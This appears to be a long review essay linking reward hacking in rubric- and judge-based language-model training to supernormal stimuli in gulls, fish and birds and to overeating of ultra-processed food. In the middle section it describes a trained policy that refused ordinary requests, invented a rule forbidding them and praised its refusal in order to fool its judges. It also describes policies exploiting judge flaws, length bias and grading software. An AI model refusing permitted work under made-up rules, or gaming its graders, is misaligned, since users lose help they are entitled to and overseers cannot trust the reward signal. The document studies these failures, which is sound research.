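A stronger judge helps more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy against a weak judge and a strong one, and used three leading models to check the criteria that each judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share of these that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions, such as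 accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

Such runs don't easily show which weakness in a judge the policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted weaknesses themselves. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which was either particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tested all four on instruction-following tasks and medical questions.

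In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Some policies ended up worse than before training. On an instruction-following test, the starting policy scored 31.7, a policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7.

The policy exploited a feature sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. In instruction-following, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality makes the policy use features that accompany good answers more often, so it is more likely to encounter the bonus.

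In the remaining two cases, the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely wrote answers with the feature. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives a clearer example, using a judge for maths problems that accepted any answer outside the required box. One policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. Another, which had not been prepared to write exploitable answers, wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never began exploiting the flaw. A flaw in a reward model therefore does harm only if the policy comes across it during training. Developers can't count on that protection when a reward model favours length, because almost every policy already varies the length of its answers.

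### Length and what rubrics leave out

Lambert calls length the most rewarded surface feature and the easiest to over-optimize. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the score a DPO policy implicitly gave it. Length predicted scores much better for small policies than for large ones, and better when the KL penalty was stronger. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features.

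Removing length from the reward does not prevent overoptimization. When researchers corrected DPO for length, the win rate still rose and then fell, and they think the correction might even make overoptimization worse. The policy may have been exploiting other features instead.

Rubrics can encourage length even when the judge applies them correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right, so a policy can score well by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. In the medical run with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of requests, while judges of the same quality without the rubric preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were much longer and contained more false claims. On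 a seven-point scale, they were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less accurate.

As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy omits some of what matters, because the rubric covers completeness but mostly leaves out conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational and that they ran each configuration only once, so the missing penalties are a likely but unproven cause.

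The same bias has distorted public comparisons between models. Lambert recalls an April 2024 paper in which a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges the answers. The smaller model did not match GPT-4 in real use. Such gaming became common enough that AlpacaEval and another test added corrections for length.

### When the gold judge is wrong too

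Such experiments assume that the gold judge can recognize good answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where it could not. They copied Gao and colleagues' design, using a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and training smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

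With judges that scored immediately, without reasoning first, most policies reached the highest possible score from their own judge. The gold score still fell by the end of training, whatever the size of the judge. Larger judges delayed this decline and raised the peak gold score, and a KL penalty did not prevent the decline. On a fixed set of answers, these judges agreed with the gold judge nearly as well as the reasoning judges did, so a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it withstands optimization.

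With the larger reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, and rose faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers inspected 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. It did this in all 100. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, even after the researchers changed its instructions to guard against the trick, so the failure could not be seen from the score curves alone.

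The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat a baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. Gao and colleagues had expected their own models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might break down once models could. Liu and colleagues' policy had only 8 billion parameters, and the experiment gives no evidence that it intended to deceive anyone, but its answers had the effect of manipulating its judges.

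Given this result, a falling gold score in the other curves is good evidence of overoptimization, because a constant bias in the gold judge could not produce the fall. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, since the policy may have learned to give answers that both judges overrate.

### Overoptimization in current training

Overoptimization is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) simulated about 30,000 small tasks, such as finding a way across a grid, with proxies that differed to varying degrees from the true reward. In 19.3% of the tasks, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimized. As in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, once the system reaches the limits of what is possible, raising the proxy further may reduce the true reward. This is less likely when the proxy is more similar to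 the true reward.

Researchers keep finding the problem in language models, whichever method they use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it in reinforcement learning, in DPO and in the selection of answers after training. It can also occur on tasks with a right answer if a model does the marking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploited judges that had no special training in marking school maths problems, using ordinary wrong solutions that the judges accepted.

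Developers can delay the decline with stronger judges, more data or fresh comparisons, and can limit it by stopping early. Stopping at the right time requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with weak judges, the training reward did not show that the peak had passed. They found a signal that needs no outside judge by comparing the probability the policy gave to an answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap narrowed as the policy learned what the rubric rewards, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in true quality. Other researchers try to fix the reward before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, describes a method for repairing faults in rubrics.

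As developers scale up reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, the proxy is increasingly a test or a grading program. Lambert describes models that exploit the graders, the test software or their tools without solving the task.

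## How animals respond to exaggerated cues, and whether the cause is the same

Gao and colleagues measured both the proxy score and the gold reward, but biologists who show animals exaggerated cues have mostly measured only the animal's response, which corresponds to the proxy score. Their experiments can show whether an evolved proxy keeps rising as a cue is exaggerated beyond the range in which selection shaped the proxy, and they offer some evidence about why. They rarely show how much the response harms the animal.

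### Gull chicks and model bills

A newly hatched herring gull begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed chicks a series of slightly different model heads and counted the pecks. A model with a long, narrow bill got more pecks than a normal one. The chicks responded most strongly to a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it hardly resembles a gull.

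Tinbergen is also famous for showing that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours, but in the data he first published, in 1948, they pecked more at a black one. He later attributed this to having presented the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to compensate. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of his models. When the red patch appeared more often than the rest, the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately and it did not get the most pecks. When all the models appeared equally often, it did. Tinbergen's adjustment was about right, although he never ran the experiment he later described.

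That replication tested the colour of the patch but not the rod. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a close relative of the herring gull. Thirty-one chicks that had hatched in an incubator, and so had never seen a parent, pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 times at a flat card model of an adult's head in profile. The study also tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation for the rod's effect, that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. If they were right, a card model of the head from below should have drawn more pecks than the profile, but it drew slightly fewer, at 16.2.

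To find out what made the rod attractive, Ross-Smith added its features one at a time to the ordinary model and showed the resulting models to 22 other chicks.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Ordinary head with a thinner bill | 10.5 |
| Ordinary head with a longer bill | 11.1 |
| Ordinary head with a red bill and a yellow patch | 13.9 |
| Ordinary head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
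| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

The stripes made most of the difference, and the gain from a red bill was small enough to be due to chance. But adult lesser black-backed gulls have no white stripes on their bills, so the rod does not simply exaggerate every feature of a parent's bill. Ross-Smith considered whether chicks mistake the rod for food, since worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks call to a model head but stay fairly quiet while they peck at a rod. Ross-Smith found some support for the food explanation, but could not rule out that the rod merely happens to excite the chicks' nervous system. If chicks do mistake it for food, the best-known supernormal stimulus is a strong version of a food cue rather than of a parent's bill, which makes it a poor parallel to a padded answer.

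The size of the effect also varies. In a second test, with 22 chicks, the rod got 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The ordinary head had received only about half as many pecks in the previous test. Ross-Smith suggests that the other models in the second test, most of which combined three of the rod's features, made the chicks peck more overall.

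Chicks also preferred intermediate sizes to the most extreme ones. Ross-Smith gave 54 chicks rods of seven thicknesses, from 1 to 12 millimetres. Pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at both 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12. Most chicks preferred stripes 2 or 3 millimetres wide to narrower ones, and 3-millimetre stripes to 6-millimetre ones. Someone designing the most attractive rod for these chicks would therefore soon reach a best size.

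### Gulls and model eggs

Adult gulls responded to egg size in a more open-ended way. The Groningen research group led by Baerends and Rudolf Drent studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, offering them pairs of artificial eggs (Ruwet 1999, *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*). A gull that finds two eggs on the rim of its nest rolls one in before the other. Many gulls also favour one side of the rim, so the group measured how much larger the egg on the other side had to be before the gull chose it. This let them express the appeal of a colour or pattern as an equivalent difference in size.

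Gulls were more likely to retrieve larger model eggs, across a range from half to twice the length of a real egg. They also had a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest models. They preferred green models, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, although most real eggs are closest to brown. They also preferred small, dark, numerous speckles on a pale background. The University of Groningen museum page's claim that the birds took little interest in colour or dots is therefore too simple.

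Size, colour, shape and speckling each seemed to add separately to a model egg's chance of being retrieved, so the researchers could combine the best value of each. Gulls clearly preferred the resulting egg, which was green, densely speckled and 50% larger than a real one, to real eggs, although no gull lays an egg like it. A reward model that gave separate points for length, politeness and tidy formatting would have the same weakness, because an answer could collect points for all three even if that combination never appeared in the training data.

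Gulls found plain models made to imitate real eggs less attractive than the real ones, so they were responding to something the imitations lacked. Gulls that sat on an odd model also learned to prefer retrieving that kind, unless it conflicted with a strong preference they already had. Herring gulls have little need to recognize their own eggs precisely, which may be why selection has left their preferences so far from the eggs they lay.

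### Tails, shells and begging calls

Malte Andersson's experiment on long-tailed widowbirds, published in 1982, comes closer than the other classic studies to measuring reproductive success. Breeding males of this African species have tails about half a metre long. Andersson caught 36 males in Kenya and divided them into groups of four. In each group he cut one male's tail to about 14 centimetres and glued the feathers to another's, lengthening it by about 25 centimetres. He cut a third male's tail and reglued it at its original length, to check that the glue made no difference, and left the fourth alone.

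Andersson then counted the new nests in each male's territory and found that males with lengthened tails gained more than the others. Males with shortened tails kept their territories as well as the rest did, so the extra length seems to have attracted females rather than deterred rivals. Ross-Smith lists this as a supernormal response. But Andersson tried only one length beyond the normal range, so his experiment doesn't show whether females would prefer a one-metre tail to a 75-centimetre one.

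A more recent experiment tested a whole range of values. *Neolamprologus multifasciatus*, a small cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika, lives and lays its eggs in empty snail shells. Longer shells in the wild usually have wider openings too, so it is hard to tell which feature a fish is choosing. To separate the features, Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, scanned one shell and printed plastic copies that varied in one feature at a time. They gave each of 80 fish 20 hours to choose among seven copies, ranging from three standard deviations below the wild average to three above, and repeated nearly every fish's test four times.

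On average, the fish's preferences peaked at 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for overall shell size, 2.1 for length and 1.4 for the width of the opening. Fish choosing at random would have averaged about zero. Bose and colleagues call the preferences open-ended because the fish tended to choose the most exaggerated shells on offer.

But the longest shell offered was not very exaggerated. The 113 wild shells they measured had a mean length of 43.2 millimetres and a standard deviation of 5.8, so three standard deviations above the mean is 60.6 millimetres, and the longest wild shell was 60. The preference for longer shells was therefore shown only within roughly the range a fish could meet in the lake, where a longer shell may well be better because the fish can retreat further from a predator. Bose and colleagues describe their extreme copies as ecologically plausible and leave a proper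 test of supernormal stimuli to later work.

Exaggeration can even reduce a response. Calls from a single cuckoo chick stimulate reed warblers, which often raise cuckoos, as strongly as calls from a whole brood of their own. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The researchers expected a similar effect. At a nature reserve in north-eastern China, they fixed a speaker near swallow nests and counted feeding visits during an hour of silence, an hour of swallow nestlings' calls and an hour of calls from cuckoos that warblers had raised. They used 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023, when they added calls from a cuckoo that swallows had raised.

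Male swallows visited less often during the calls of both warbler-raised and swallow-raised cuckoos than during silence or the calls of swallow nestlings. Females visited less often only during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos. The evidence for swallow-raised cuckoos is weaker because all the calls came from one older chick, which the researchers had recorded on a phone. The two sets of cuckoo recordings were also quieter, at about 62 and 59 decibels, than the swallow recordings, at 66. The lower volume might explain why the cuckoo calls drew fewer visits than swallow calls, but not why they drew fewer than silence.

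A cue is therefore supernormal only for a particular receiver. Cuckoo calls evolved to work on the cuckoo's usual hosts, and a call that works on warblers can deter swallows. Similarly, an answer that exploits one reward model may not work on another, although the trick that Liu and colleagues' policy learned also worked on a judge that was not used in training.

### Peak shift and two overlapping hills

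Animals can acquire a preference for an unfamiliar cue within days, so researchers can study what causes it. In an experiment published in 1959, H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a lit disc. Pecking earned food when the light had a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. For four groups, the disc sometimes showed a longer wavelength, and pecking then earned nothing. The unrewarded wavelength was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, depending on the group. A control group had no unrewarded colour.

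Hanson then showed all the birds a range of wavelengths without food and counted pecks. The control birds pecked most at 550 nanometres. Birds that had learned to ignore a slightly longer wavelength pecked most at around 540, a colour that had never earned them food, and they pecked at it more than the control birds pecked at 550. The shift was greatest when the unrewarded colour was closest to the rewarded one. A rat that learns to choose a rectangle over a square would probably show little or no peak shift unless the two shapes were very similar.

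The psychologist Kenneth Spence had suggested an explanation in 1937. Reward raises an animal's tendency to respond to the rewarded cue and, to a lesser degree, to similar ones, so the tendency forms a hill centred on that cue. Lack of reward forms a hill of reluctance around the unrewarded cue, and the animal's response depends on the first hill minus the second. If the hills overlap, the subtraction lowers the side of the first hill nearer the unrewarded cue more than the far side, so the peak moves away from that cue. Spence's theory predicts the direction of Hanson's shift and its dependence on distance. It doesn't predict the higher rate of pecking, since subtracting reluctance can only make the hill lower.

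A shifted preference can also be sensible. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones trained chicks on rewarded and unrewarded colours and examined their peak shift with a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities using evidence. They point out that pigment, gloss and lighting can all change the colour that reaches the eye. An animal that has found food behind orange and nothing behind red might do well to prefer a yellower orange, because it is less likely to be a red object in odd light. This advantage has a limit, and Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe peak shift as a directional but limited preference.

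### Why selection can leave a response rising

In *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, Staddon (1975) applied the same reasoning to inherited responses. Suppose that gulls often come across objects smaller than their eggs, such as pebbles, but rarely or never egg-like objects that are much larger. A gull that retrieves pebbles wastes effort and nest space, so selection acts against responding to small objects but not against responding to very large ones. As in Hanson's training, the unrewarded cue is on only one side of the rewarded one, and the strongest response can be to objects larger than the gull's own eggs.

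Staddon's argument explains why a response is free to rise beyond the natural range, but not why it should rise instead of staying level or falling. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on how insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals respond to unfamiliar cues, and found that the pattern of response depends on how the cue changes. Some changes, such as shifting a light's wavelength, rearrange a constant amount of stimulation across the sense organs. Responses then peak close to the familiar cue and fall on both sides. Other changes, such as making a sound louder, increase the amount of stimulation. Responses then often keep rising, and can become much stronger than the response to any familiar cue.

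These patterns were largely the same for learned and inherited responses, and Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. This is good evidence that both kinds of response can overshoot for the same reason, at least in animals.

An earlier paper, Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, proposes a mechanism. It represents each cue as a pattern of activity across an animal's receptors and measures the similarity of two cues by how much their patterns overlap. Suppose that an animal's response equals the overlap with a rewarded cue minus the overlap with an unrewarded one. Doubling a light's brightness makes the same receptors roughly twice as active, so both overlaps roughly double, and so does the response. Changing the light's colour moves the activity to other receptors, which reduces the overlap with the rewarded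 cue.

The shell-dwelling fish fit this division fairly well. They favoured larger shells, which are more of the same thing. When Bose and colleagues offered a normal shell and a mirror image that coiled to the left, 28 of the 34 fish that chose took the normal one. The two shells were the same size, but almost every shell in the lake coils to the right. A larger egg also fills more of a gull's view, so gulls may treat size much as other animals treat brightness.

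Some preferences seem to have existed before any trait they could apply to. According to Ross-Smith, female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males wearing artificial crests, although males of the species have no crests. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, showed pairs of printed patterns, one of white dots and one of white stripes, to 95 finches from 12 species. Hungry birds directed about 62% of their looks at the dots, and whether they had dotted plumage made no significant difference. When the birds had eaten, the share was 56%, which was not reliably above half.

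Mizuno and Soma suggest that an ancestor without dots already preferred them, perhaps because it searched the ground for seeds. The birds only looked at the patterns, so the experiment does not show that dots help a finch find a mate. In Mizuno and Soma's explanation, a response that selection shaped for finding food may appear in another context. This differs from Staddon's account, in which a response that selection shaped for eggs extends to sizes beyond the largest egg. Ross-Smith's suggestion that chicks mistake the red rod for food is closer to Mizuno and Soma's explanation.

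### A size detector outside its range

A small numerical example shows how a detector can overshoot without making any mistake on the cases that shaped it. Suppose that it has to accept objects of about size 1.0 and reject objects of about size 0.6. The two kinds are equally common, and each varies around its average with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2. The best possible way to tell them apart is then a straight-line score:

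$$\text{score} = 10 \times (\text{size} - 0.8)$$

The formula that turns reward-model scores into probabilities also works here, if the probability is that an object is acceptable and a score of 0 means even odds. An object of size 1.0 scores 2, which gives a probability of 88%. An object of size 0.6 scores −2, which gives 12%.

An object of size 1.5 scores 7, so the detector gives it a 99.9% probability of being acceptable. That is higher than the probability it gives a typical good object, even though only about one good object in 160 is that large. At size 3.0 the score is 22 and the probability is practically 100%, although a good object of that size would be ten standard deviations above average and would never turn up.

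The calculation is correct for the choice it was designed for, which is between good and bad objects. Something of size 3.0 is very unlikely to be a good object but even less likely to be a bad one. The score depends only on how those two likelihoods compare, so it can't show that an object belongs to neither group.

A detector built on Spence's two hills can pass the same test but respond quite differently outside it. One such detector subtracts a hill of height 0.6 centred on size 0.6 from a hill of height 1 centred on size 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.3.

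| Size | Straight-line score | Two-hill score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2.0 | −0.19 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 1.08 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 2.0 | 12.0 | 0.00 |

Both detectors accept size 1.0, reject size 0.6 and respond a little more strongly to 1.08 than to 1.0. Examples near the two trained sizes would hardly distinguish them. The straight-line detector's score continues to rise for ever, while the other's peaks at about 1.08 and has almost vanished by 2.0. (The scales differ, so only the shapes are comparable.)

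The difference matters most when something searches for the highest score. With the two-hill detector, the search would end at an object 8% larger than a typical good one, which is probably harmless. With the straight-line detector, it would produce larger and larger objects until something else stopped the search. Gulls choosing eggs behaved more like the straight-line detector, at least up to twice normal size, and chicks pecking at rods of different thicknesses behaved more like the two-hill detector.

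### The same steps in a reward model

A reward model that learns from pairs of answers can learn "more is better" in much the same way. Answer length is the familiar example, and the table compares it with a gull's response to egg size, as Staddon explains it.

| Step | A gull and egg size | A reward model and answer length |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the response | differences in how many young gulls leave | differences between the network's predictions and people's choices |
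| Which cases it covers | eggs, pebbles and other things that gulls come across | answers of the lengths in the training data |
| Which errors it corrects | retrieving pebbles or leaving eggs out | scoring the answer that people rejected above the one they preferred |
| What it leaves uncorrected | the response to eggs that no bird lays | the scores of answers longer than any in the data |
| What decides the response there | the gull's senses and nervous system | the network's design and the trends it learned |

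Training pushes a reward model towards the straight-line detector in one respect, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. If people choose an answer of length 1.0 over one of length 0.6 (in thousands of words, say), training can fit that choice by raising the longer answer's score, lowering the shorter one's, or both. The simplest way to do both is a score that increases with length. With the straight-line score above, the difference is 4 and the predicted chance that people prefer the longer answer is 98%. For a comparison that nobody has asked people to make, between answers of length 1.5 and 1.0, the same score predicts a 99% chance that they would prefer the longer one.

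Comparisons also provide less information than the consequences that selection acts on. When a person prefers one answer to another, the network doesn't learn whether either is good. A gull that sits on a stone instead of an egg loses a chick regardless of what else was near the nest. So selection could in principle produce gulls that don't respond at all to anything unlike an egg. It seems to have done so for flat models, which gulls leave where they are, but not for large ones, because gulls don't come across any.

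If the detector's examples also included bad objects of size 1.5, a linear score could not separate 1.0 from both 0.6 and 1.5. The score would have to rise with size and then fall. Comparisons that include very long answers can correct a reward model in the same way. Gulls would be corrected only after very large false eggs had appeared in nests for many generations.

This comparison explains how a reward model could come to overrate length, but it does not show that any particular network extrapolates linearly. Modern reward models combine thousands of learned features, and extremely long answers tend to be unusual in other ways too.

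### Where the likeness breaks

Ghirlanda and Enquist's review suggests that responses typically keep rising only when a stronger cue produces more activity in the sense organs. Along many other dimensions, animals respond most to cues close to the ones they know. Evolved proxies may therefore be less vulnerable to exaggeration than the famous examples suggest, because biologists looking for supernormal stimuli tend to report the cues that work. It is unclear whether the same division applies to reward models, which have no eyes or ears whose activity grows with the cue. A longer text gives a network more to process but does not necessarily make any one signal stronger.

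Animals also have other responses that can interfere with their response to an exaggerated cue. The gulls' fear of the largest eggs held back their preference for size. The chicks in ten Cate and colleagues' experiment lost interest in the model they saw most often, and Ross-Smith found that chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience. A reward model has no such competing response to lower its score for a padded answer.

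Another difference is that researchers created the extreme cues in the animal experiments, whereas reinforcement learning itself produces more of the answers that score highly. Baerends and Ross-Smith made their physical models, and Andersson glued on the feathers. An animal experiment is therefore more like testing a reward model on a set of strange answers than optimizing a policy against one.

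The evidence about harm differs most of all, because the animal experiments mostly stopped at the response.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What would measure the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chicks and the red rod | pecks in 30 seconds | food received, and survival |
| Gulls and model eggs | which model the gull retrieved | young hatched and raised |
| Widowbird tails | new nests in each male's territory | young that each female raised |
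| Fish and shells | which shell the fish occupied | survival and young |
| Swallows and cuckoo calls | feeding visits in an hour | survival of the swallows' own young |
| Reward-model optimization | proxy score and gold reward | people's own judgements of the answers |

Andersson's nest counts measure the mating success of males, which produce the signal. Females respond to the signal, and the experiment did not show whether those that chose males with lengthened tails raised fewer young. In Tian and colleagues' study, the swallows' response is at least close to something that matters, because nestlings need food. But the calls lowered that response, so the swallows did not pursue an exaggerated cue.

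A biologist could produce a counterpart to Gao and colleagues' curves of gold reward by placing model eggs of increasing size beside a gull's own clutch, recording which eggs the bird covered, and counting the chicks that hatched at each size. From the retrieval experiments, we can predict that the gull would attend more closely to larger models, at least until fear took over, but not at what size, if any, it would start to neglect its own eggs. The 43 papers in which Robertson and Blumstein found both a preference and a cost are better evidence of harm than any of these experiments. However, showing that animals prefer the worse of two options does not reveal how strong a cue must be before it begins to do damage.

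## Food, feeds and chatbots optimized against human responses

In feeding trials, researchers can weigh both the food and the participants, so they measure some of the harm as well as the response. Food companies search for what people respond to by trying out recipes and continuing to make the ones that sell. Social media companies pick posts people are likely to react to, and chatbot developers train their models partly on users' ratings.

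### Two weeks on each diet

Most of the trials concern ultra-processed food, a term from the NOVA system, which classifies foods by how and why manufacturers process them. Ultra-processed products are industrial mixtures of cheap ingredients and additives with little whole food. They include sweets, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals.

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) reports a trial in which 20 adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. Staff offered participants about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets had nearly the same calories, fat, sugar, salt and fibre.

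People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, an increase of about a fifth. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. All the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, but in the final week people still ate 459 more kilocalories a day on it than on the unprocessed diet.

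This is strong evidence that something about the ultra-processed menu made people overeat, though it doesn't show that the food was a supernormal stimulus. Hall and colleagues mention the suggestion that companies engineer such food to be supernormally appetizing, but they did not design the trial to find out why people ate more.

The simplest version of that suggestion is that the food tastes so good that people can't stop eating. Participants rated the meals after the first bite, and the ultra-processed ones scored 4.8 points higher on a 100-point scale, a difference that chance could explain. Ratings of hunger and fullness were also similar. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* concludes that these results fail to confirm that the food was "hyperpalatable". But with only 20 people, the true difference in pleasantness could be as large as 11 points, and first-bite ratings may not reveal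 much about how pleasant the food is later in the meal.

### Calories per gram

Another possible explanation is energy density, the number of kilocalories in a gram of food. The two menus matched in energy density only because the researchers counted drinks, in which they had dissolved fibre supplements for the ultra-processed diet. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kilocalories per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06. Drinks do little to make people feel full, so Hall and colleagues think the denser solid food probably contributed to the overeating.

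In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 1,680 meals from this trial, leaving out drinks and snacks. The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and supplied 719 kilocalories, while the average ultra-processed meal weighed 424 grams and supplied 830. At 666 grams, the ultra-processed meal would have supplied about 1,300 kilocalories, so eating less of the denser food offset about four-fifths of the difference in energy density.

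Just over half the weight of the unprocessed food came from items with less than 1 kilocalorie per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people choose these partly for their vitamins and minerals, and so eat fewer calories. They developed this explanation after the trial, and it still needs to be tested in a separate one, because people may instead have filled up on bulky food.

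Protein may also matter. The ultra-processed menu contained slightly less of it, and people ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets. If they kept eating until they had enough protein, they would have eaten more fat and carbohydrate on that menu. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the extra calories.

A later trial was designed to separate energy density from palatability. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* describes measuring palatability either by asking people how pleasant a food is or by calculating a value from ingredients such as fat and sugar. The trial used the second method to choose its foods, so "hyperpalatable" here describes what a food contains. Participants spent a week on each of four diets, which had similar amounts of fat, sugar, salt and fibre overall.

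| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Kilocalories per gram, without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed, dense and hyperpalatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |
| Ultra-processed, dense | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, neither | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |

Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results from 18 of a planned 36 people, so the final figures may differ. Daily intake differed between diets by about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 kilocalories. The three smaller gaps add up to the largest, as they would if each were the step from one row of the table to the next. If so, cutting the hyperpalatable share lowered intake by about 200 kilocalories, halving the energy density lowered it by a further 630, and replacing the remaining ultra-processed food lowered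 it by another 170. The 200 and 170 kilocalorie differences could be due to chance. People's ratings of how pleasant the meals were did not differ significantly between diets.

If energy density is the main cause of overeating, the evolved proxy that fails is probably fullness, not pleasure. Fullness helps people judge how much energy they have eaten, but it depends partly on the bulk of the food, so people feel no fuller than usual after a dense meal even though they have eaten more calories. Elizabeth's example of artificial sweeteners is the reverse, because a sweetened drink gives the usual signal with too few calories. Dense food would then be a case of evolutionary mismatch without an exaggerated cue.

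### Eating speed

People eat soft food quickly and may finish a large meal before they feel full. In the 2019 trial, participants ate 17 more kilocalories per minute on the ultra-processed diet. Those whose eating speed differed more between the diets also tended to differ more in intake, though the correlation was only moderate.

In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) compared two menus that were both about 95% ultra-processed, one made up of foods whose texture slows eating and the other of foods that people eat quickly. The menus were matched for liking, portion size and energy density, and 41 adults ate each for two weeks. They ate 369 kilocalories a day less on the slow menu, and the gap did not shrink over time. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reports that slower textures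 also reduced intake in an 11-day trial.

These results count against ultra-processing as the explanation, since two ultra-processed menus had such different effects. But eating speed can't explain everything either, because in Hall's interim results people ate at about the same speed on all four diets, yet their intake differed by up to 1,000 kilocalories.

### Fat and carbohydrate together

The combination of fat and carbohydrate may be the best candidate for a supernormal stimulus in food. In 2018, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues found that people value foods containing both more than foods with the same calories mainly from one. Brunstrom and colleagues give the example of a croissant, compared with cheese (mostly fat) or pretzels (mostly carbohydrate). They note that other researchers have since repeated the finding in the United States and Britain, and that some attribute it to separate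 reward pathways in the brain for fat and carbohydrate, whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

Something similar happens in rats. *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats* reports that rats with unlimited ordinary food ate about as much of a fat and carbohydrate mixture as of a snack food. Neither fat nor carbohydrate had this effect alone.

To measure how evenly a food combines the two, Brunstrom and colleagues used a blend index:

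$$\text{blend index} = 1 - |2x - 1|$$

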